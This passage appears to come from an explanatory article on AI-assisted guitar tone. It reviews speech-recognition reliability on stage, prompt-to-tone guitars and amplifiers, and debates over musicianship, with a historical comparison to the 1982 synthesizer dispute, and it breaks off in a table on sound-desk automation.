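Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Naeem and colleagues recorded short commands from ten speakers and found an error rate of 4.1% in a quiet room, 6.8% with office noise at 50 decibels, and 14.2% in a public place at 70 decibels.

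The worked example has 12 words, counting "dotted" and "eighth" separately. At an error rate of 14.2%, the recogniser would make an average of 1.7 mistakes in it, and even one can change the sound. If it missed "dotted", the echo would come after 250 milliseconds instead of 375, changing the rhythm of the guitar part. A rock stage often exceeds 100 decibels, at least a thousand times the sound power of the loudest of those three tests. A microphone close to the singer's mouth would make up for some of that, as it already does for the audience.

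Background music also makes speech harder to recognise. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that even moderate background music can substantially reduce accuracy, often more than steady noise does, because it keeps changing. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested recognisers with background music, crowd noise and emotional speech, and found failures that tests with clean speech had missed. A singer shouting over a drum kit would combine all three conditions.

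The type of mistake matters as much as the number. *Commanding at the Speed of Sound* (2026) describes a system that finds objects in aerial photographs from spoken instructions. A small speech recogniser got more than a third of the words wrong on real recordings, and 57% with a noisy microphone. Some of the errors changed which object the instruction referred to. Similarly, a guitar that confused "echo" with "octave" would play the wrong effect in front of an audience.

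Singing creates a further problem, because the recogniser has to distinguish lyrics from requests. If it changed the guitar sound whenever it picked up the word "dark", singing "The Dark Side" could set it off by accident. A wake word, like those used with household speakers, would help, but the audience would hear that too unless something cut the microphone off from the loudspeakers. A switch could do this, but a guitarist with a finger or foot free to press a switch could use it to recall a preset directly, without speaking.

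Muscle sensors can also let guitarists change sounds while keeping their hands and feet free. In *Muscle-Guided Guitar Pedalboard*, Lionetti, Turchet and colleagues attached sensors to guitarists' muscles and trained a network to recognise the gestures each player chose for recalling presets. Seven expert guitarists tried it, and on average they liked the idea. A gesture makes no noise and leaves the voice free, but it can only recall a sound that the player has already set up.

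In Awesome Foundation's *Voice-controlled audio effects*, a musician who can't use foot pedals because of lower-body weakness describes building a voice-controlled device for practice and concerts. The software already lets the musician apply effects by voice and then go back to singing. The device will also speak its settings aloud for players who, like the musician, have impaired sight.

The builder would have to assume that the recogniser will sometimes get a mid-song request wrong. The safest arrangement would limit spoken requests to a short list of presets that the crew had tested at full volume. The guitar could show the recognised request on a small screen and wait for a tap before changing the sound. It would also need a button to restore the previous sound and a limit on loudness, since a mistaken jump in distortion can make an electric guitar howl with feedback.

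## Guitars and amplifiers that already take requests in words

When Bellamy's remark became news, Enya Music, which makes carbon-fibre guitars, was already selling an electric guitar with an app that changed its tone on request. It had announced the guitar four months earlier. The amplifier company Positive Grid was selling software and an amplifier that worked in much the same way. TemPolor was also selling an "AI guitar", but its AI wrote the music.

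### Enya's Inspire Pro

Premier Guitar's *Enya Music Introduces Flagship Inspire Pro Smart Guitar* (2026), a press release dated 21 July, lists more than 50 built-in amplifiers and effects, a 20-watt speaker and "prompt-to-tone AI". Otherwise, the Inspire Pro is a fairly conventional electric guitar, with six strings, magnetic pickups and a whammy bar.

Enya Music's phone app probably lets players describe a sound to its AI aloud, although Enya is slightly inconsistent about this. The product page, *INSPIRE PRO SD*, says players can describe a sound "through a text or voice prompt", but an answer further down the page mentions only text. Premier Guitar's *A Guitar With a 20-Watt Speaker Built In?*, which introduces a video demonstration by Tom Butwin, also refers to written or spoken prompts, but Premier Guitar may have relied on Enya's description. Players can also give the app a live recording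 or a picture.

The app returns three presets for the player to listen to and choose from, which suits a vague word like "dark". The player can then rearrange the effects and adjust each one by hand.

The player makes the request on the phone, and a chip in the guitar processes the sound. Enya says this chip "powers our AI tone generation", which may only mean that it runs the finished preset. The product page doesn't specify whether the phone, the guitar or a remote server interprets the words. Enya also promises "zero latency" there, which no digital processor can achieve, though few players would notice a delay of a few milliseconds.

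The guitarist still plays every note on the Inspire Pro. A touch-sensitive bar on the body can vary a setting during a song or cut the sound for a stutter, much like the touchpad and kill switch on Bellamy's guitars. The Inspire Pro also contains the effects, which his touchpad guitars only control, so it meets his 2020 wish for an instrument that does something impressive straight out of the box. A wireless pedal with four switches changes presets, so a player could ask for sounds at home and recall them by foot on stage, where voice commands are least reliable. The battery lasts about five hours with the speaker on, or eight through a cable, and the guitar works like any other electric with the power off.

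Enya charges $899 for the SD model, which has pickups from the American firm Seymour Duncan, and $649 for the AL, which has Enya's own. In Britain, Andertons' *Enya Inspire Pro SD Smart Electric Guitar In Phantom Silver* lists the SD for preorder at £899, less than a third of the starting price Engadget gave for Bellamy's signature MB-1.

There is little independent evidence of how well the AI works. Butwin argues in a demonstration that even a die-hard traditionalist could find a use for the guitar, but the demonstration is not a critical test. Guitar World's *Why virtuoso Ichika Nito is impressed by this amp modeler-meets-electric guitar* (2026) reads like an advertisement. It promises Eddie Van Halen's "brown sound" in seconds, and its praise from two well-known players also appears on Enya's product page. None of the five guitarists quoted on that page mentions the AI. They praise the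 amplifiers, the processing power and the feel of the instrument.

### Positive Grid's BIAS X

Positive Grid has been selling prompt-to-tone AI for longer. According to Guitar World, the company introduced Spark AI, which made guitar tones from prompts, with its Spark 2 practice amplifier. It then developed the idea in BIAS X, a computer program that was on sale by January 2026.

A BIAS X user either types a description or uploads a track with a guitar sound to imitate. The AI returns a preset, and the user can ask for changes in further messages. The program has 33 amplifier models and 63 effects. Pairing one amplifier with one effect already gives 2,079 combinations before any settings are adjusted, so the AI can save a guitarist a lot of searching.

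According to Sound On Sound's *Project*, BIAS X runs on its own or as a plug-in inside recording software. The guitarist plugs a guitar into the computer and plays all the notes. The retailer Thomann's Norwegian product page, *Positive Grid BIAS X*, lists it at 1,650 kroner.

Users' opinions of the AI are mostly favourable. MusicRadar's enthusiastic *How I found a faster way to get the guitar tones* describes waiting only a few moments for a preset. Josh, a NoiseQuest reviewer, found the AI well implemented and fun to use. In the blog post *Creating a Vox Chime preset in Bias X, Hogwarts AND Hog Warts*, the blogger tried a couple of times to get only one sound, the bright ring of a Vox amplifier. The blogger enjoyed the AI and liked the sound, but thought users needed some skill at writing prompts. The program also put a heavy load on the computer's processor and required an internet connection,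 which suggests that at least some of the AI runs on a server.

Thomann's customers were less enthusiastic, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, but only four had left a rating. The only one to write a review called the program "A.I. infested", but complained mostly about other things, such as features missing from the older BIAS FX software and a login that expires after a day. In November, Weller (2026) reported in *Positive Grid adds NAM support to BIAS X* that the program could now also load Neural Amp Modeler captures.

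### Positive Grid's Reactor

The Reactor is an amplifier with a 12-inch speaker, and Guitar Center says that it uses the BIAS X modelling engine. It is unclear whether Positive Grid designed it to take spoken requests. Sound On Sound's *Positive Grid launch Reactor amp range* first says that users can create sounds with a "voice, text or image prompt", but then lists the three methods as text, image and audio. The audio option is for imitating a recorded sound. In Positive Grid's description of the phone app, users likewise type, take a photo or supply a recording. An owner could probably still dictate a request, since most phones can convert speech to text for the app.

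The best account of what the AI gets right and wrong is Korff's full review for Sound on Sound, *Positive Grid Reactor* (2026). After each request, Korff waited "a minute or so" for a written reply and a handful of tones to try. He inferred that Positive Grid's servers choose the amplifier model, effects and settings, then send the values through the phone to the amplifier. A minute's wait rules out requests in the middle of a song, but the amplifier can store the tones and then work without the phone.

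Korff began with the sounds of famous guitarists, including Jimi Hendrix and John Frusciante of the Red Hot Chili Peppers. The first tone in each set was almost always the closest match. For well-known songs, he judged the results "easily 'professional cover band' quality", and he got them much faster than he could have built them himself. For an obscure Monster Magnet B-side, the AI reproduced the general character of the sound but not the exact effects.

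He also asked for the introduction to the Chili Peppers' "Under the Bridge". The result was good, but the low notes were too clean and there was some chorus, a shimmering effect he did not hear on the record. He asked for no chorus and a bit more "saturation and weight in the lower mids", meaning more distortion and more strength in the range just above the bass, and that fixed it. A guitarist would work with a human technician in the same way, and being able to make such corrections matters more than a perfect first attempt.

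Korff's oddest request was for the sound of six Boss Metal Zones, a notoriously harsh distortion pedal, connected one after another with the gain at maximum. The app replied that the Reactor had room for only one distortion effect and didn't include a Metal Zone. It substituted a different distortion and turned up the gain on a modern amplifier model. Korff thought the result was not far from what he had hoped for, but it also showed him that the AI was choosing and adjusting parts from a fixed collection and could not invent an effect that the collection lacked.

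Pictures gave mixed results. The app recognised a photo of a Roland Jazz Chorus amplifier and produced usable "glassy" tones. It also turned one of Korff's selfies into a "melancholic, lo-fi bedroom pop" sound, which is hard to call right or wrong. Recordings were the weakest method. When Korff played the app a complete song, the tone it returned was often far from the original. Bass, drums and voices overlap with the guitar in a finished recording, so software has to work out which part of the sound to copy. Recordings of a guitar alone worked better, but the results were still inconsistent.

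Other reviewers like the amplifier but disagree about the AI. In Popular Science, *Positive Grid REACTOR Intelligent Guitar Amplifier review* (Coke, 2026) calls the AI "genuinely useful". Coke, who has played for nearly 30 years, liked that one request usually produced a set of related tones for rhythm, lead and backing parts. But he still needed trial and error, and he thought advanced players might benefit less. MusicRadar's *The app is where things get both wild and a little weird* praises the sound but calls the AI app clunky and "brilliant in flashes". Korff found the app slick, though he would have preferred to use a computer. None of these reviewers compared the AI's settings with a skilled technician's in a blind test, so their verdicts are informed opinions about convenience as much as accuracy.

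The doubt about advanced players is fairly strong in Bellamy's case. Korff got his best results by asking for sounds that many people have already described, copied and argued about, while Bellamy has spent 25 years looking for unfamiliar ones. Bellamy also likes to stack distortion effects, and an AI limited to one would have trouble with that. A feature called Tone Memory might help, since it is supposed to adapt the sound to the owner's playing over time. "The more you use it, the more it sounds like you," the company told Guitar World. Korff did not test that claim in his review.

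The Reactor costs £299 or $349 in its 50-watt version and £379 or $449 in its 100-watt version. It works with any electric guitar, so Bellamy could already try most of his idea with one of his Manson guitars. In *There’s no limit on the variety of sounds*, Hunter (2026) recommends the 50-watt version for home, recording and small gigs. The Reactor also has an output for a concert sound system, which Bellamy could use when Muse play arenas.

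Mooer's Future Flex may also belong in this group. Weller (2026), in *Mooer debuts Future Flex, a next-gen amp modeler with a built-in speaker*, reported on 21 November that the Chinese effects maker had launched the device, an amp modeller with AI. However, "AI" can also refer to the neural networks that imitate amplifiers, and the Future Flex runs the A2 version of Neural Amp Modeler, so the label alone does not show that it takes requests in words.

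### TemPolor's Melo-D

A photo caption in Tinney's RadarOnline article says the TemPolor Melo-D has entered the market. TemPolor, a brand of the Chinese company Quwan Technology, advertises the Melo-D as the world's first generative AI guitar. The Melo-D is a generative music system, which makes it different from the product Bellamy described, although that label makes them sound alike.

A Melo-D user can hum a tune, type a description, enter a series of chords or upload a recording. According to GamesBeat's *Melo-D unveiled as 1st generative AI guitar*, which follows TemPolor's announcement, the AI can turn the humming into a guitar solo and the description into a complete song with lyrics and a synthetic singer. It can also turn a recording into tablature, which shows where to put the fingers, in less than three minutes. Users can choose from ten tones, such as acoustic or electric guitar,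 but they do so from a menu.

If someone typed "dark rock with a slow echo" into both products, the Reactor would load a distortion, an amplifier model and an echo, but make no sound until the owner played something. The Melo-D could produce a rock song with melody, chords, arrangement and vocals.

TemPolor promises that the Melo-D's core functions work without a phone, through a built-in 2.4-inch touchscreen. TechRadar's *A lot of musicians will be infuriated* describes generating tunes through a companion app, so buyers evidently have both options. The guitar also has Wi-Fi, which TemPolor mentions in connection with "cloud-based AI updates". It is unclear from that phrase how much of the music the guitar can generate offline.

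The user still plays the Melo-D by hand, strumming or plucking six paddles instead of strings, while coloured lights on the neck show where to press. According to Guitar World's *The world’s first generative AI guitar creates playable parts from user prompts* (2026), a chord typically needs only one finger, where an ordinary guitar often needs three or four. A player following the lights controls when each chord sounds and can play it well or badly, much as in the video game Guitar Hero. But the AI may have chosen the chords, and it can also supply a backing track.

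People can also play the instrument themselves. KrASIA's *No practice required* describes a freestyle mode with single notes laid out as on a real fretboard. In *Temporal Melo-D AI guitar review*, Pereyra first tried the Melo-D without its AI features and found it much like a sampler, a device that plays back recorded sounds. He could pluck a melody on it, although the paddles were less responsive than strings.

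Pereyra, who received the Melo-D free from its maker, thought it was fun and well built. He was less satisfied with the AI, which accepted only short prompts and gave him no fine control over the finished composition. Users have fewer options for changing one part of a Melo-D song, such as the second verse, than for adjusting a sound on the Reactor, where they can remove the chorus effect and keep everything else.

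TechRadar's reviewer, Carrie Marshall, was more worried about where the AI had learned its music. TemPolor told her that its own platform used royalty-free music, but in its published answers to customers, TemPolor also mentions AI models from other firms. Its Tunee service includes models from developers that musicians have sued for copyright infringement. Marshall was not sure that she could use the Melo-D with a clear conscience. Prompt-to-tone products raise less of this problem because they return settings, which they can recommend without copying songs. However, Positive Grid says it trained the Reactor's engine on more than a million tones, and the App Store listing *REACTOR* does not explain who made them.

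TechRadar reported early offers of $349 and $379 for the Melo-D on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Pereyra and Guitar World gave a planned retail price of $449, and by August Yanko Design's *The $599 AI Guitar That Finally Makes Playing Easy* (2026) listed it at $599. A real beginner's guitar can cost $200. TMTPost's *全球首款生成式AI吉他天谱乐即将推出Pro款*, published in September, put sales in the first six months at more than 30 million, presumably yuan, which would be about $4 million. It also reported that a Pro model was coming, with a more sensitive playing surface and lessons in plucking with separate fingers, so TemPolor now expects more playing skill from its customers than it did at first.

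The anonymous source's warning about machine-made music applies to a song from the Melo-D, but not to the Inspire Pro, BIAS X or the Reactor, which produce no music until somebody plays.

### What nobody was selling

| Product | What the user supplies | What the AI returns | Where it runs | Who plays the notes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enya Inspire Pro | Text, speech, a picture or a recording | Three presets | Request in a phone app, sound in the guitar | The guitarist | $649 or $899 |
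| Positive Grid BIAS X | Text or a recording | A preset | Computer, with an internet connection | The guitarist | 1,650 kroner in Norway |
| Positive Grid Reactor | Text, a picture or a recording | Several presets | Request in a phone app and probably on a server, sound in the amplifier | The guitarist | $349 or $449 |
| TemPolor Melo-D | Humming, text, chords or a recording | Solos, backing tracks, songs or tablature | Instrument or phone app, with Wi-Fi | The user, the AI or both | $349 to $599 |

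None of these products lets a guitarist talk to the guitar and get a new tone from it. The Melo-D takes requests on the instrument itself, but it plays music in response instead of changing its tone. Enya comes closest, but its owners have to talk to a phone. To let them talk to the guitar, Enya would need to put a microphone in the Inspire Pro and connect it to the software that now receives requests through the app. That would help someone with both hands on the strings, but it would be a much smaller invention than the headlines about Bellamy implied.

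Bellamy is interested in combining digital systems with analogue instruments, which would take more work. The AI in the Inspire Pro, BIAS X and the Reactor adjusts digital imitations of amplifiers and pedals. A Reactor owner can connect a real fuzz pedal and place it anywhere in the signal chain, but still has to turn its knobs by hand.

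## The objection that talking to a guitar would replace skill

The anonymous source in Tinney's article accuses Bellamy of inconsistency and argues that a voice-controlled guitar would make musicianship unnecessary, make guitarists less individual and break the link between a player's hands and the sound. These arguments deserve a reply even though the source is anonymous.

### Musicianship

The source worries about technology that "could take musicianship out of the equation", and adds that fans don't admire Bellamy for telling a computer what sound to make. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

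1. Fans admire Bellamy for what he physically does with a guitar.
2. On an AI guitar, the machine would make the sound and Bellamy would only ask for it.
3. His playing would therefore no longer matter.

The claim about fans is largely true, though they presumably like the songs and the singing too. The claim about the machine depends on what "sound" means. On the Reactor or the Inspire Pro, the AI sets the tone and the owner still has to play. Someone who can't play the riff from Muse's "Plug In Baby" still couldn't play it with better distortion. Bellamy would still have to do everything fans admire him for, so the argument fails against the guitar he described.

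The objection is stronger against the Melo-D, since a performer who left the notes to its AI would give the audience little playing to admire. A Premier Guitar column on AI makes a similar point about the player's satisfaction, arguing that AI cannot replace the experience of pushing through frustration to master a riff. A player using software that only sets the tone would still have to work through that frustration.

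The source's point that guitarists spend decades "discovering their own sound" is stronger, because finding a tone is a skill in itself. Owen includes experimenting with tones among the "irreplaceable skills" that players learn in cover bands, although he also accepts that Positive Grid's Spark AI helps with developing tones. A writer who tested the same AI for Guitar World's *AI could potentially do anything from teaching us better technique* expects it to improve until turning an amplifier's knobs is "a thing of the past". If that happened, fewer guitarists would learn what the knobs do.

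How much that matters depends on why someone wants the tone. Korff begins his Reactor review with a remark by the author Joanna Maciejewska, who wants AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she can do art and writing, and not the other way round. He doubts that the line between laundry and art is so clear, and guitar tone supports his doubt because it can be either. For a covers band that needs the sound of a famous record by Friday, setting the amplifier is a chore. For Bellamy, whose songs often depend on a strange tone, it is close to composition. He would give up part of his art if he accepted whatever the software offered. But he already shares that work with technicians and still decides what to keep.

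Some of the skill would also survive in a different form. Korff could correct his Red Hot Chili Peppers tone because he heard a chorus effect that wasn't on the record and knew what to call it. A beginner might notice that something was wrong without knowing what to ask for.

### Individuality

Another concern in the source is that AI could strip away "the very qualities that make great guitarists special". The reasoning seems to be that great guitarists found their own sound by experimenting. If players could get a sound by asking, they would stop experimenting, ask for much the same things, and so end up sounding alike. The doubtful step is that players would ask for much the same things, which is not explicit in the source.

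Guitarists have long shared presets, which make their tones more similar but not their playing. Sound on Sound's list of reviews for April 2026 includes one of a Neural DSP program designed to reproduce John Mayer's tones. Everyone who buys it can load the same settings, but few will be mistaken for Mayer, for the same reason that C.C. DeVille still sounded like himself with Eddie Van Halen's equipment.

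AI could still narrow the range of tones more than presets have. A guitarist who scrolls through a menu comes across sounds they weren't looking for, whereas one who asks for "warm" hears only what the software associates with the word. Stylianou and colleagues found that people sometimes choose very different settings for the same description. If one popular product gave them all the same settings, it would replace their different ideas of warmth with a single one. Korff's results also suggest a bias towards familiar tones, since the Reactor was better at famous ones than at an obscure B-side.

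Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of guitarists the same songs, letting one group ask an AI for tones while the other turned the knobs, and measuring how much the tones within each group differed. The experiments by Chu, Doh and their colleagues measured how well settings matched a word, but every tone from an AI could match its description perfectly while the tones as a whole became less varied.

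In *Joe Bonamassa has changed his tune on AI*, Weller (2026) reports that Bonamassa, an American blues guitarist, had just listened to 200 blues records and heard the AI music generator Suno on "a few" of them. This suggests that Suno's music has a recognisable sameness, but he may have been wrong about some of those records, and he wouldn't have noticed any on which AI fooled him.

According to AI Music Unmuted's *Steve Morse on AI Recreating His Lost Performance* (2026), Bill Evans used AI to fill in a missing part of a live recording, and Steve Morse, formerly of Deep Purple, couldn't tell where his own playing stopped and the reconstruction began. The podcast's summary adds that AI still struggles with context and feel. But the copy sounded like Morse rather than like everybody else, so an individual style is evidently easier to copy than many guitarists would like, at least when the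 system has the rest of the performance to work from.

Tone may become a more important way for guitarists to stand out. In *Joe Satriani and Steve Vai think guitar is reaching its technical limits* (Kielty, 2026), Satriani predicts a rebellion against the current wave of virtuosity. If listeners lose interest in speed, a guitarist who accepts a standard tone from an AI will give up one of the remaining ways to be distinctive, so ambitious players will have a strong reason to keep adjusting the tone.

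### Hands, instrument and amplifier

The source's deepest objection is that asking AI to do the creative work interrupts the "connection between your hands, the instrument, and the sound", so the player loses "something fundamental". A guitarist strikes a string, hears the result and adjusts the next stroke, and much of the value of playing lies in that exchange.

Prompt-to-tone software need not interrupt a song. Once it has loaded the settings, the guitarist plays, listens and adjusts as before. In another Premier Guitar column, the writer worries that AI will make music too easy to be worth making, but hopes that the feeling of a guitar vibrating against the body will endure. Bellamy's guitar would preserve that feeling because it would still have strings and a body.

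The objection does apply to the search for a tone. A guitarist who slowly turns a knob hears every stage between dull and bright, and may stop at one they hadn't expected to like. A spoken request skips those stages, although a slider like the one Yu and colleagues propose would restore some of them. Players can also request only what they can put into words.

Few people would have thought to request the swirling noises in Queen's 1977 song "Get Down, Make Love." MusicRadar's *“No Synthesizers”?* explains that the noises, which many listeners take for a synthesizer, are Brian May's guitar through an Eventide Harmonizer, a pitch-shifting device. One control is set far too high, so the device feeds its output back into itself and the pitch spirals up or down. Software trained on ordinary settings would be unlikely to suggest this one, and a limit meant to prevent feedback on stage might rule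 it out.

Justin Sandercoe, a guitarist who teaches online, thinks some "vibe and mojo" goes missing in digital equipment, but he doesn't know how to describe it and allows that he may be imagining it. If it changes how he plays, he argues, "then the difference is real". That is a sensible answer to anyone who dismisses the feeling because it didn't show up in a blind test. He was writing about digital tone in general, but his difficulty is worse with a prompt, because a player can't ask for a quality they can't describe. Sandercoe uses both kinds of equipment and sees no need to choose.

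AI can also produce accidents. It can return several tones in the time it takes to set one by hand, and some of them will be wrong in interesting ways. Nobody could have predicted the "bedroom pop" tone that Korff got from a selfie. A guitarist could start from a result like that and adjust it by hand, which would bring back much of the old search for a tone.

Guitarists already combine real amplifiers with digital modellers. Stephen Carpenter of the metal band Deftones told MusicRadar that, around the time of the album *Diamond Eyes*, he used real amplifiers in the studio as a reference. He adjusted a digital modeller by ear until its tone matched the amplifier's, then put the amplifier away and recorded with the modeller.

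### A guitarist who could no longer play

These objections assume that the guitarist is physically able to play. Samuel Smith, the London songwriter who hums his tunes into a phone, has Parkinson's disease, and tremors, stiffness and fatigue have taken away most of his ability to play. Hasnath (2026) reports in *AI is splitting the music world* that doctors diagnosed him in 2020 and that his playing got worse during the year or more he spent on his second album, *The Art of Letting Go*. Smith felt he could either stop being creative or find another way to create.

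He used the generative systems Suno and Udio on one of the album's eight tracks, an instrumental called "Horizon", to turn his humming into demos for the session musicians. He did not intend to use any of the generated audio in the finished recording. The musicians on the album included the dobro player Jerry Douglas, who has won 16 Grammys, and Smith sang with the band in a Nashville studio.

Smith used AI to help him explain "Horizon" to other people, but he also played guitar on the recording, in a duet with the jazz guitarist Julian Lage that he calls "the last breath of my guitar playing". He hadn't been able to play for months, but in the studio his arm loosened for about ten minutes.

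Ruaidhri Mannion, a composer who teaches at Brunel University of London, compares such tools to affordable recording software, which opened music-making to many more people. He thinks they could give people the confidence to approach an ensemble or an orchestra, but warns that relying on them too much could interfere with the trial and error, frustration and collaboration through which musicians develop. His warning is milder than the anonymous source's objection and more convincing, because it depends on how much someone uses the tool. Smith had played for years and still experienced frustration with the tool, needing many attempts to get a convincing demo.

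The source of the systems' training music is also disputed. Three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal later settled with Udio, and Warner with Suno. Both AI companies deny infringing copyright. In February 2026 a group of artists and activists published an open letter called "So no to Suno". They welcomed responsible AI as a creative tool but objected to mass-distributed songs that dilute musicians' royalties, and Smith's demos are very different from those songs.

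Smith's case supports generative systems more than it supports Bellamy's idea. A guitar that changed its tone on request would have done little for him, because he needed help with the notes. It could do much more for someone who can play but can't work pedals, like the musician with lower-body weakness who is building a voice-controlled device with the Awesome Foundation. Speaking to the equipment would let that player use a skill they already have.

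### The synthesizer dispute

Musicians had a similar argument over synthesizers. In January 1982, the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizers in place of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May, the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* quotes that wording from a book by Dylan Jones.

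The motion came from one branch of the union, though people often retell this as the union banning the synthesizer. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, writes that the motion never became official policy and that the national executive passed a "much more nuanced" resolution that November. MusicRadar agrees that the motion never became policy but describes the executive's resolution as a ban. Both say that the union lifted a ban in the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with there never having been an official one.

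The union's general secretary, John Morton, supported the milder version in One Two Testing's *Gig Tactics* (1985). He said complaints about synthesizers came from people whose interests had suffered and did not amount to a policy. Morton had a reason to make the union look sensible, but MusicRadar also found no report of anyone enforcing a ban.

Some of the 1982 language resembles the criticism of Bellamy. Q107's *Ongoing History Daily* quotes the union's complaint that music was "being threatened as an artform". But the main concern was musicians' work. Morton argued that if a job was worth ten people, ten people should do it. He accepted synthesizers in groups, but expected trouble if an arranger hired two string players and a synthesizer to avoid paying for a full section.

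The union had good reason to worry. *Musicians as Workers* (Cloonan, 2014) describes how cinema orchestras lost work when films with recorded sound replaced the silent films they had accompanied. By one estimate, 12,000 to 15,000 British musicians may have lost their jobs by 1932. The union's membership fell from just over 20,000 in 1928 to 6,740 in 1936, although the economic depression contributed.

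By Morton's standard, Bellamy could use an AI guitar on Muse's songs without objection. The guitar would not put a string section out of work, though it might leave less work for technicians and preset designers. A producer who used a generative system to avoid hiring a band would be much closer to the case Morton had in mind.

Queen's objection to synthesizers was about credit. According to MusicRadar's article on the band, the sleeves of their second to fifth albums carried the boast "No Synthesizers!", though Queen Vinyls' *From Harpsichord to Synthesizer and beyond* gives the wording as "Nobody played synthesizers". The drummer, Roger Taylor, explained that it "got up our noses quite a lot" when the critic Chris Welch mistook May's layered guitars on their first album for synthesizers and praised them.

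Freddie Mercury admitted in 1977 to "a terrible aversion" to synthesizers, so MusicRadar goes slightly too far in concluding that Queen never hated them. The band still used them heavily on *Hot Space* in 1982, the year of the union branch's motion. Listeners often mistake the solo on "I Want to Break Free" for May's guitar, but a session keyboard player performed it on a synthesizer.

Bellamy could run into the problem that annoyed Queen, because listeners who know that a guitarist uses AI may credit the software with sounds that the guitarist worked out by hand. The anonymous source similarly says that fans could question "what they're actually hearing". A note on the sleeve would still be a reasonable remedy.

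The synthesizer's later success shows that musicians can mistake a new instrument for a threat to music itself, but not that such fears are always mistaken. The synthesizer's defenders were wrong about some things too. *Synthesizers*, a 1983 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports supporters' claim that there is no danger of the synthesizer replacing any legitimate instrument. It also includes the question of why anyone would hire six horn players and a drummer when one synthesizer and a drum machine could do the job.

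The technologies also differ in how much work they leave for musicians. Somebody has to play or program a synthesizer, and Morton seemed to expect drummers to move towards programming drum machines. A system that writes, plays and sings a song from one sentence leaves musicians much less to do. The precedent is therefore more reassuring about Bellamy's guitar, which would still need a guitarist, than about the Melo-D.

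### Musicians for and against AI

The producer Flying Lotus has made the same comparison. A MusicRadar headline quotes him likening the backlash against AI music to the old complaints that "Auto-Tune sucks" and "drum machines have no soul". Other well-known musicians have taken sides, though mostly on AI in general.

Several of them are in favour of AI. Scapelliti (2026), in *Peter Gabriel says yes to AI*, reports that the former Genesis singer considers it an extraordinary creative tool and expects it to change humanity fundamentally. Kielty reports that Vai thinks it could help musicians make something better than a "superficial ripoff". Weller reports that Bonamassa used to warn about AI but now believes it could give new artists "a leg up". Bonamassa has also begun to accept digital modellers after years of championing vintage equipment, so his change of mind about AI may be part of a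 wider change in his attitude to new technology.

Brian May mocked Meta's attempt to recreate a Queen album cover, which Kielty (2026) reported under the headline *Brian May proves “We actually don’t need AI”*. The headline puts him on the other side, but the album cover has little bearing on guitars.

Nuno Bettencourt, the guitarist of the American band Extreme, objects on musical grounds. MusicRadar quotes him as saying that imperfections are what make musicians shine and that AI will always sound "sterilized". In the same article, Dream Theater's keyboard player, Jordan Rudess, describes an AI application that replicated his playing style, and argues that musicians who understand the technology can become emotionally involved with it. Morse's experience also counts against the claim that AI will always sound sterilized. Bettencourt is talking about AI that writes and records songs, whereas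 Bellamy would still supply the imperfections on the guitar he described.

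## AI at Muse's concerts and the demand for real musicians

The anonymous source in Tinney's article finds it "ironic" that Bellamy believes audiences increasingly crave authentic music while he explores AI-powered guitars. He does both, and if an iHeart report is right, Muse's concerts already use AI to control some of the sound. Whether he contradicts himself depends on which part of a concert has to be authentic.

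In Mendelson's iHeart story, which Real Rock 105.7 and other stations carried, Bellamy says he expects live music to be "trending upwards, with real musicians playing". He thinks people will crave it because "it's the only thing we know is real". His reasoning seems to be that listeners can no longer be sure a person made a recording, but can still watch a person play.

He had said much the same to the British newspaper *The Sun* in June. According to Viply's *Matt Bellamy* (2026), a German report of that interview, he thinks young people are moving away from pop, hip-hop and dance music towards something raw and chaotic. He argues that AI dominates their homework, music and art, so they are drawn to what they know is real. His evidence was his own family, chiefly a 22-year-old stepson and a 14-year-old son, and he admitted that he might be wrong. Young people with a rock musician in the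 family may not be typical of their generation. Bellamy also earns money from concerts, so he has a financial interest in the prediction, though that doesn't make it false.

### The report of an AI system at the sound desk

Mendelson reports that on the current tour an AI system operates parts of the sound desk, "adjusting controls and volume levels on certain songs". He doesn't name the system or its maker, or attribute the statement to anyone. It may come from the Guitar.com interview he links to.

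The sound desk is at front of house, where an engineer mixes what the audience hears. Every microphone and instrument has its own channel on the desk, and some instruments use several. Each channel has a fader (a sliding volume control) and an equaliser. The engineer keeps the singer audible over the guitar, turns the guitar up for a solo, and corrects for the hall's echo.

The engineer also affects tone. According to Premier Guitar, Wolstenholme's bass reaches the desk on four channels: an untouched signal, a clean amplifier sound and two distortions. If the engineer turns up one of the distortions, the bass sounds rougher even though Wolstenholme is playing the same notes. An AI system that controlled these levels would therefore do part of what Bellamy wants an AI guitar to do.

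Marc Carolan has mixed Muse's concerts since the summer of 2001, according to *Muse Of The World* (Frost, 2016). On the band's previous big tour, he worked at a digital desk with racks of older equipment on either side, the trade magazine Mix reported. One person can't move dozens of faders at once, so engineers were using two kinds of automation long before anyone called it AI.

A stored cue is a group of mixing desk settings that the engineer saves in rehearsal and recalls during the show. At the start of "Madness", for example, one button could raise the bass by 3 decibels and add an echo to the voice. A timing signal can also trigger the cue, which keeps the sound in step with the lights and video. The desk makes the same changes every night, even if Bellamy has a cold and is singing quietly.

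Automatic level control measures the sound and adjusts its volume in response. The most common device is a compressor, which turns down loud moments. Suppose the engineer sets its threshold at −20 decibels and its ratio at 4 to 1, so that every 4 decibels above the threshold come out as 1. If Bellamy shouts at −8 decibels, which is 12 above the threshold, his voice comes out 3 above it, at −17. The compressor has reduced his volume by 9 decibels, and it stops reducing it when he sings softly again.

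A level rider is slower and works more like an engineer moving the fader by hand. If the engineer wants the voice 4 decibels above the guitar and it is only 1 decibel above, the rider raises the voice by 3 decibels over the next second or so. But a simple rider may turn the microphone up whenever Bellamy stops singing, which makes the cymbals louder because the microphone also picks up the drums.

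Machine learning can help with that problem. Engineers could train a neural network on recordings to distinguish a voice from a cymbal, so that the rider responds only to the voice. They could go further and train a system on finished mixes to learn how loud a voice usually is in a chorus and set the balance itself. It would be fair to call either system "AI", but calling a compressor "AI" would overstate what it does.

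| Method | What triggers a change | Does it respond to that night's playing? | Who chooses the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cue | The engineer or a timing signal | No | The engineer, in advance |
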